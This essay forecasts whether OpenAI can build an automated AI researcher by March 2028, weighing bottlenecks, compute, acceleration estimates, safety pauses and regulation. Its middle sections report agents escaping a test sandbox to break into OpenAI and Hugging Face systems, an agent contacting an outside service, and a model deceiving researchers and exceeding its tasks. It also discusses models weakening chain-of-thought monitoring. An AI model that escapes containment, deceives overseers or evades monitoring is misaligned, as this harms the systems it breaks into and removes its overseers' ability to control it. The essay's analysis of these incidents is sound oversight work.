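Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems. They had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and they could state exactly what a proof had to establish. Even then, a person helped with the approach. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike a proved theorem, which is true everywhere, a training method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one. Wen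 and colleagues' agents found a method that easily beat the human baseline on small models but made no significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

Pachocki is more optimistic. In April he said there was "a definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and that many of OpenAI's best researchers had trained as mathematicians. The second point is weak, because people who are good at mathematics are often good at other things for reasons that may not apply to a model. But his September essay suggests a better argument. He wrote that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but had chosen not to prioritize this. About six weeks later, OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof. If they found it without much special training, the proof is a sign of general ability, some of which should help with planning research.

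### How much the remaining human work slows everything down

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents make 60 percent of the work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6. The other 40 do not change, so the project now takes 46 hours, and the whole has become about 2.2 times faster rather than ten. In general, if agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

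| Share of the work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the first row, even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speed-up above 2.5 times. To reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, agents that work ten times as fast would have to cover about 89 percent of the work. Once agents speed up the rest of the project, the unchanged 40 hours grow from 40 percent of the total to 87 percent. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

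The formula assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs the same amount of each kind of work and more of one can't make up for less of another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as varying between fields, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. Bottlenecks in AI research are probably weaker than the formula assumes. When experiments take less work to run, a team can try five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to try.

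The formula also leaves out how well the planning is done. If deciding what to work on takes only 5 percent of researchers' time, people could keep doing all of it and research could still speed up by as much as twentyfold. But if agents took over these decisions and made them badly, a laboratory might run ten times as many experiments, each a third as likely to be worth running. It would get about 3.3 times as many useful results and spend much more on GPUs.

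### Compute as a second limit

At first sight, recent evidence suggests that compute matters less than people thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. (One reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.)

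OpenAI's models show the same pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers have to test many recipes before the final training run to find one that trains a strong model with little compute, and each test uses GPUs. Pachocki also said in September that meaningful algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute".

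Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt that puts numbers on this:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents multiplied research labor by ten and compute stayed the same, progress would be 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times, as fast. If compute also doubled, it would be about 4.8 times as fast. To make progress five times as fast through labor alone, OpenAI would need about 19 times as much labor. Unlike the earlier formula, this one has no ceiling, because it assumes that enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing experiments that use less of it.

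That assumption is least plausible for ideas that only help much at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each token. In its hypothetical example, the design might save 10 percent in a training run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Someone who tested it only on the small model could easily discard it. An automated researcher would therefore need either large experiments, which are expensive and slow however smart the researcher is, or the judgment to predict which small gains will grow.

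People at OpenAI make these predictions now. Pachocki said in April that the company sets aside a large part of its compute for the methods it thinks will scale best, even though it could always use those chips to slightly speed up many smaller things. For each method, his team asks whether they understand it, whether it will scale, and whether it is a one-off or something they can build on. The 2028 system would have to answer such questions well, or leave them to people and wait for the answers.

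### Why the distance may be shorter than it looks

Pachocki thinks agents will learn planning and judgment as they learn to do longer tasks, not as the separate abilities described above. He reasons that a model that learns to finish a year-long task has to learn to plan and to evaluate partial progress. He also expects some of this to happen without any new method, because models get a better idea of what good half-finished work looks like as pretraining improves them. He thinks they would therefore manage longer tasks even if OpenAI did not scale up reinforcement learning.

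This is a good argument about planning within a project but a weaker one about choosing the project. Many graduate students who have learned to plan a four-year thesis still depend on an adviser for the topic. This weakness matters less if OpenAI judges the 2028 system by the October 2025 wording, because a system can deliver a larger project that someone else chose.

Agents also may not need to do research the way people do. Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of human tasks would miss progress made in an entirely different way, and that AI systems might not need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing memos. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including compute. At that price, a laboratory can afford to try many bad ideas for each good one, provided it can test them on small models and identify the good ones.

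The most important argument is that the intern only has to help people build the next system, which then helps them build the one after that. It does not have to turn into the researcher by itself. This feedback has probably begun at Anthropic, where METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

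Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling means AI is speeding up the researchers themselves much more than twofold:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms come from labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
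3. The easy ideas go first. After several months at the faster pace each new one takes more work, so the speed-up now has to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If either number is roughly right, bottlenecks inside a researcher's day are much weaker than in the 60 percent example, because under the strict formula agents would have to do at least 90 percent of the work to make people ten times faster.

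There are good reasons to doubt the numbers. Cotra's estimate inherits any error in METR's doubling, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but training compute is separate from compute for experiments. Outsiders can't settle the dispute using METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

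How far the feedback goes depends on how fast research gets harder. Davidson measures this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In a simple case, hardware is fixed and every gain in efficiency returns as an equal gain in research input. If r is 0.5, doubling the input makes the algorithms 1.4 times as efficient, and the next two rounds add factors of 1.2 and 1.1, so the gains shrink toward nothing. The same doubling with an r of 1.2 gives a factor of 2.3, then 2.7, then 3.3, and progress keeps accelerating. Ideas that work only at scale make r look higher than it is, because companies measure the gains while their training runs are also growing. Davidson thinks this bias is small.

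OpenAI doesn't need an intelligence explosion to meet its date. If its research sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's has, OpenAI would make as much progress in the 18 months between the intern announcement and March 2028 as it would have made in three years at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would make about two years' worth. Some people expect AI to speed up AI research faster than that. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

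But METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers. If the feedback mostly improves work agents already do well, OpenAI could have a far better intern by March 2028 and still depend on people to decide what is worth doing.

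## Pauses and safety limits that could delay the 2028 date

OpenAI could solve every technical problem in building an automated researcher and still miss its March 2028 target if the company or a government decides the system is too dangerous to train or use. This is a realistic possibility, since between July and October 2026 OpenAI paused training on some of its most advanced models twice and cancelled a planned release.

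### The pauses of 2026

In July, during an internal test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents got out of their closed environment and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the company later called the incident a "warning shot".

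On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reworked their experiments to comply. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

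On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused all internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

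The slowdown was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the restrictions began, and announced its research intern on 6 September.

On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system caught an agent that had contacted an outside service from a training environment. It flagged the contact within 15 minutes, but the work ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, during the halt, it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

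*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In testing, however, it had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

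Of all these events, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably matters most for the 2028 goal, because an agent needs persistence to finish a three-month project alone, but a very persistent agent may treat a security restriction as one more obstacle. One shelved model is weak evidence that useful and dangerous persistence tend to grow together. If they do, OpenAI will have to decide whether to shelve a model more often as it gets closer to an automated researcher. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so the setback delayed customers by roughly a month.

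The two training halts took up about 25 days, or 18 percent, of the 20 weeks from 20 July to early December. If OpenAI kept pausing at that rate, it would lose a little under three months of training on its best models by March 2028. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, this would cut the projected time horizon for that date from 590 hours to about 350, which is still nearly nine working weeks. The actual loss might be smaller, because work on other models continued during the first halt. It would be larger if the pauses grew longer as the models became more capable.

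### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also published figures on how its researchers responded to the August restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that fall. These numbers are enough to work out Astra's share of the total before the restrictions. If that share is a, then

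0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

which gives a share of about 0.255, or roughly a quarter. The next table sets the total before the restrictions at 100.

| Reinforcement learning on | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | −15.1 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | +12.8 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | −2.3 | 97.7 |

OpenAI cut its work on Astra by more than half, but its total work fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers found other uses for the chips almost immediately. This suggests that restricting one dangerous model may do little to slow AI research.

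It does not show that research continued at the same speed, though. Researchers had presumably been using Astra for experiments they considered valuable, and what they ran instead was probably worth less. The figures also cover only one week. Moving the work was fairly easy because Astra used only a quarter of the chips. If it had used 80 percent, the other models' allocation would have had to triple to offset the same share of the fall.

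The shutdown of 20 July, by contrast, sharply reduced researchers' total use of compute for reinforcement learning. It restricted a service that training runs on many models used, so researchers couldn't avoid it by switching models. A limit on shared infrastructure can slow research as a whole, unlike a limit on one model.

Whether safety limits delay the March 2028 target depends more on which models they cover than on total GPU use. OpenAI will presumably build its automated researcher from its strongest models, so restrictions on those could delay it even if all the company's GPUs remain in use. Researchers can test many ideas on weaker models in the meantime, but ideas that only help at large scale have to wait for the largest runs.

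Safeguards also use compute when research isn't paused. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covered (inference means running a model rather than training it). If monitoring added that much to all research compute, the same total compute would support 17 percent less research. In Greenblatt's model, where progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45, progress would then be about 8 percent slower. By March 2028 that would add up to a delay of a little over a month, which is small compared with a single long pause.

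### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

In "An Alien Mind", Pachocki gives a reason to expect more pauses. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so OpenAI cannot infer from its training methods that a model is safe. It has to check, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there.

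Pachocki wrote that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it out. He therefore expected general AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". In his view, no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

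It would be especially hard to monitor an automated researcher's chain of thought, because a large research project would involve weeks of tool use and messages between many agents.

But low confidence in monitoring delays a project only if someone acts on it, and Pachocki did not say how far confidence would have to fall before OpenAI stopped. He also thought better methods might restore confidence, such as monitors that directly examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI had already started using simple detectors of this kind in August. His essay is better read as a prediction of more frequent pauses than as a commitment to any particular one.

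### The reasons to keep going

Pachocki also gave reasons to continue. He thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI systems, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before attackers could use them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

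Many of the attacks would come from systems that OpenAI does not control and could not stop by pausing, so the argument for continuing in order to build defenses is not quite circular. The bigger problem is that every laboratory can make the same argument, so none has to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. In its new policy, which Axios quoted, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Pachocki recognized the danger and wrote that the need for defenses must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

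Defense is a reason to build strong security models, but those models don't have to be able to do AI research. Automated alignment research is a more direct reason to keep the 2028 date. Pachocki argued that progress in alignment had usually depended on general progress in AI, and that laboratories should direct automated research toward new alignment methods. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment work into the secure research environments first, so some of the work most useful for an automated alignment researcher could continue while other experiments waited. An agent that can design and run a good alignment experiment can probably do the same for a capabilities experiment.

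OpenAI kept its March 2028 deadline in the 6 September post that described the summer's pauses, claiming "strong progress" toward an automated researcher by that date. The phrase is vague, but OpenAI could easily have used the post to drop or soften the date on safety grounds. However, the post came before the second halt and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Within a week, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

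### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal with a system that no customer uses, so its rules for training and internal use matter more for the date than its rules for release.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop a training run or drop a release if the evidence of safety is insufficient. OpenAI treats internal use as a large increase in risk because the model can then reach the company's source code and infrastructure. An automated researcher would need much of that access to be useful. It might also involve an enormous number of agents at once. OpenAI gave the example of a team of 10,000 that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem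 in mathematics.

The rules could become stricter still. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each one, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough. If rivals agreed, pausing would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage, and it would probably pause more readily.

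The October 2025 version of the goal also conflicts with OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fully automated AI research counts as Critical, so if a system fully met the October description, OpenAI's own rules could forbid the company to develop it further without new safeguards.

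Astra got past its Critical rating for cybersecurity in under a month, but cybersecurity risks have familiar remedies, such as isolating the model and limiting who can use its most dangerous skills. OpenAI has no comparable remedies ready for full RSI. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". That limit is not absolute, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

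The September 2026 wording, a researcher that works "under human supervision", mostly avoids this conflict. OpenAI could build such a researcher while people still made enough of the decisions to keep the system below the Critical threshold. Its safety rules therefore give it a good reason to build a less autonomous system than the researcher Altman and Pachocki described in 2025.

### What governments could do by March 2028

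So far, the US government has mainly tried to slow OpenAI's releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Such a request does not prevent OpenAI's own researchers from using a model.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government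 require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A limit on capability growth is the measure most likely to stop OpenAI from building an automated researcher, but it would probably come too late to affect the 2028 date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so Congress would have had to pass it by September 2026 for them to apply in March 2028. The MONITOR Act's approval rule covers releases, so OpenAI could still build the researcher and use it internally. The power to block dangerous models could matter more if a regulator could use it against internal systems.

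OpenAI has asked for rules broadly like these. Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, and called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. In June Altman and Pachocki had already proposed an international organization that could coordinate such a slowdown. Their support makes a law somewhat more likely, but Congress has little time to pass one and put it into effect before March 2028. Unless another serious incident makes lawmakers move much faster, OpenAI is more likely to miss the date because of a voluntary pause than an order from Congress.

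## How much the first date supports the second

OpenAI met the intern deadline in a summer when it twice held back its own research for safety reasons. That success could support any of three conclusions about March 2028: that OpenAI can predict its research progress and deserves more trust about the later date, that the intern goal was too easy for meeting it to be much evidence, or that AI is improving so quickly that March 2028 is too late an estimate.

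### The case for each conclusion

One reason to put more trust in the March 2028 target is that Altman and Pachocki announced both dates on the same day for the same research program. They also knew things about OpenAI's unreleased models that outsiders did not. To get the intern date right, they had to judge how far those models would improve in 11 months and whether researchers would hand work to the models. They were right to within a month, even though a security incident in July disrupted training. If they had been guessing, they could easily have missed by half a year or more, as OpenAI did with its target of a billion ChatGPT users.

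Nobody at OpenAI seems to have made this argument in full, but the company invites it. OpenAI followed its claim about the intern directly with a claim of "strong progress" toward the researcher, and Altman's remarks at DevDay also invite the argument.

The skeptical case doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have been dishonest. Gear Live objected in its headline that OpenAI was grading itself, but OpenAI's control over the timing matters too. The company could have waited until September to announce a system that was ready in July, and the goal's loose wording let it declare success even if the system was still slightly short by then. On the day he announced the goal, Pachocki also said it was "actually quite close." By September 2026, any leading laboratory could probably have announced an intern of this kind, even one with no hope of building an automated researcher by March 2028.

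People who think March 2028 is too late rely mostly on evidence from Anthropic. After METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI possibly less than a year away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

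OpenAI's intern would fit this view if it was early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, show how early results can shift later dates. They compared actual progress in 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later raised this figure to 75 percent. At the 65 percent pace, the takeoff they had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

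The same method can also bring a date forward. If OpenAI had its intern by July 2026, as Noam Brown's praise of GPT-5.6 suggests, it needed about nine months instead of 11. At that pace, the researcher would take about 24 months instead of the 29 OpenAI allowed, and would be ready in the autumn of 2027. But a single milestone is very little evidence from which to estimate a pace.

### A worked example

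One way to compare these arguments is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that OpenAI will have its automated researcher by March 2028, and the evidence is the company's announcement that it met the intern goal. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of success in 2028 was 40 percent before the announcement, so that out of 100 possible OpenAIs, 40 are on course to meet the 2028 target and 60 are not. If 90 percent of those on course announce the intern on time, they make 36 announcements. If 60 percent of the others also announce it on time, because the goal is loose and fairly near, they make another 36. Half of the 72 announcements then come from companies that are on course, so an on-time announcement raises the chance of success in 2028 from 40 to 50 percent.

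In general,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the prior odds of 40 to 60 by the likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 gives even odds. A strict outside judge would pass fewer of the companies that are off course. If only 20 percent of them passed, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Then 36 companies on course and 12 off course would pass, and the chance that a passing company is on course would rise to 75 percent.

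| Who judges the intern | Passes if on course | Passes if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance for 2028 after a pass | Chance for 2028 after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 50% | 14% |
| A strict outside judge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 75% | 8% |

The last column shows how a missed deadline would have changed the estimate. When the company judges itself, a pass raises the chance of meeting the 2028 target by 10 points and a failure lowers it by 26. The failure matters more because a pass was already likely, and people learn less from events they expected. So someone can consistently believe that the intern's arrival is fairly weak evidence for the target and that its absence would have been strong evidence against it.

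### What sets the ratio

Anthropic's case shows how much an assessment of AI progress can depend on who makes it. In August 2026 the company said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup in the private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

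Anthropic had a reason to stay below a warning threshold, and OpenAI to reach a goal. Small choices about rounding and wording decide a borderline case, so neither company needed to invent data. OpenAI's intern was borderline on tasks of a few days, where its success rate with some human help was perhaps as low as 8 percent.

An outside judge can also be too strict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by 4 September and counted only one as a hit, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025, which came true in software on a more generous reading. If a judge passed only 40 percent of the companies on course and 20 percent of the rest, the ratio would be 2 and a pass would raise the chance to just 57 percent.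 The best judge here is one who can tell the two groups apart, which takes more than strictness.

The difficulty of the goal also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends entirely on how hard the questions are, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if they are all about whether the sun will rise. The intern goal was harder than that, because only the faster of the two trends published as of October 2025 reached two-day tasks by the deadline when extrapolated.

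Meeting the goal was therefore evidence that AI had kept up the faster pace, but METR's tests of public models showed the same thing with better methods. Anyone whose 40 percent estimate already accounts for those tests should raise it by less than the example suggests when OpenAI announces its intern, to avoid counting the same progress twice.

The ratio also depends on whether the two goals need the same abilities, which probably matters more than the grading. Suppose the judge is strict, but the 60 companies that will miss the 2028 goal do so for two reasons. In 30 of them, agents stop improving in general, so only 20 percent pass the intern test. In the other 30, agents become excellent interns but never learn to choose problems or judge results, so 90 percent pass. The 60 companies then produce 6 + 27 = 33 passes, compared with 36 from the companies on course. A pass therefore raises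 the chance of meeting the 2028 goal to only 52 percent, almost the same as when OpenAI graded itself.

A long safety pause in 2027, like missing judgment, could keep OpenAI from meeting its March 2028 target even if it had built a good intern. So even the best possible audit of the intern could provide little evidence about the most likely ways for OpenAI to miss that target.

It is unclear how separate the abilities are. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen work inside AI companies as on METR's tasks. On those figures, the same model can handle easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times longer than the randomly chosen ones. The author had expected the 20-fold gap to be about fourfold,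 which suggests that even people who follow the field closely find it hard to predict one ability from another.

Faster coding also may not lead to good ideas more often. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis of how much researchers gain from faster coding, one participant reported that their team could now test product ideas more quickly and cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

Some evidence points the other way. In its August forecast, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and designing experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on these tests. The tests use tasks with checkable answers, so they probably overstate the model's skill, but they measure something close to what the researcher needs and the intern lacks. If results like these hold up on messier problems,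 fewer companies would get stuck at the intern stage, and the intern's arrival would be stronger evidence for the March 2028 target.

Finally, OpenAI forecast the intern 11 months ahead and the researcher 29 months ahead, and forecast errors grow quickly with time. Suppose someone in October 2025 was unsure whether time horizons would double every four months or every seven. The two rates lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.3 after 11 months and 8.6 after 29. A laboratory 11 months from a deadline can also rely largely on methods it already has, as OpenAI did for the intern. The researcher due in March 2028 may need methods that nobody had found when OpenAI chose the date.

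But this difference is shrinking. In December 2026 the researcher is about 15 months away, not much further than the intern was in October 2025. If OpenAI is good at forecasting a year ahead, a specific statement from it in spring 2027 would deserve much more weight than its original one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticized Anthropic's forecast for lacking intermediate predictions. OpenAI could usefully predict what share of month-long research projects its agents will complete alone by mid-2027.

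A ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the announcement by itself. The ratio is above 1 because the goal was a real test of whether fast progress would continue. But a ratio above 2 is hard to justify, because the most likely reasons for OpenAI to miss its 2028 target would not have stopped it from building an intern.

### When a target brings about its own success

OpenAI's dates helped to shape its plans as well as describe them. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", in a remark quoted by Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). According to MIT Technology Review, by March 2026 the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, and the company had brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability around that goal. Once leaders have publicly announced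 a date, a team that needs chips or engineers to meet it has a strong argument for getting them, and the leaders will be embarrassed if the team fails.

In the worked example, this extra effort makes a company more likely to reach the intern goal whether or not it is on course for the researcher, so reaching the goal is weaker evidence of its foresight. If the effort raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 for a company that is on course and from 0.6 to 0.8 for one that is not, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and success lifts the chance for 2028 to only 44 percent. But if OpenAI will put the same effort into the researcher, the starting figure of 40 percent was too low.

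OpenAI's handling of the intern is good evidence that it is determined to build the automated researcher it plans for March 2028. It treated the intern very differently from Superalignment, which never got the chips it was promised, and it has shown no sign of losing interest in the researcher. This evidence is more relevant to the 2028 target than anything about the intern's abilities.

A public target is a more reliable forecast when the main obstacle is a lack of something the company can supply, such as engineers, GPUs or management attention. This was true of much of the work on the intern. Researchers needed models that were good at coding, tools that let agents use the cluster, and permission to spend freely on tokens, and OpenAI could decide to provide all of these. Getting the whole research organization to use agents in its daily work was partly a matter of persistence.

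The target is a worse guide when the obstacle is a missing idea, because a company cannot schedule a discovery by giving it higher priority. It is also worse when people can satisfy the target's wording without achieving its purpose. A team under pressure to announce a researcher by March 2028 could choose larger projects that happen to be easy to check, or count a person's corrections as "supervision". Effort spent on one milestone can also slow progress toward the next. OpenAI could have spent the year making its agents excellent at well-defined tasks, which helps with the intern goal, while learning little about how to train research judgment.

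A deadline for automating research pushes people to give agents more access and autonomy sooner, which makes an incident like the one in July somewhat more likely. A serious incident could delay OpenAI by more time than it saved by rushing.

### Outside forecasts of automated AI research

Outside forecasters mostly avoid OpenAI's term, and their milestones differ widely. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time they forecast. For a milestone 15 months away, that would move the date from March 2028 to between mid-2029 and autumn 2030.

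Her own definition of fully automated AI research is demanding. Research counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all of its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She contrasts this with "adequacy", the point at which AI working alone could make any progress, however slow. A system that delivered one larger project by itself would arguably meet OpenAI's October 2025 wording once it had passed adequacy, even if the company would make far less progress without its researchers. Fortune described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which is a higher standard than OpenAI's latest wording requires.

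The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in the spring, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo was using a simple model of how much AI speeds up software engineers. He put the speed-up at 2 times, assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus one) would double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be November 2027.

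An Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, and in August Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. His was the earliest forecast in the group, so all of them thought OpenAI's March 2028 target was probably too early for a system that strong.

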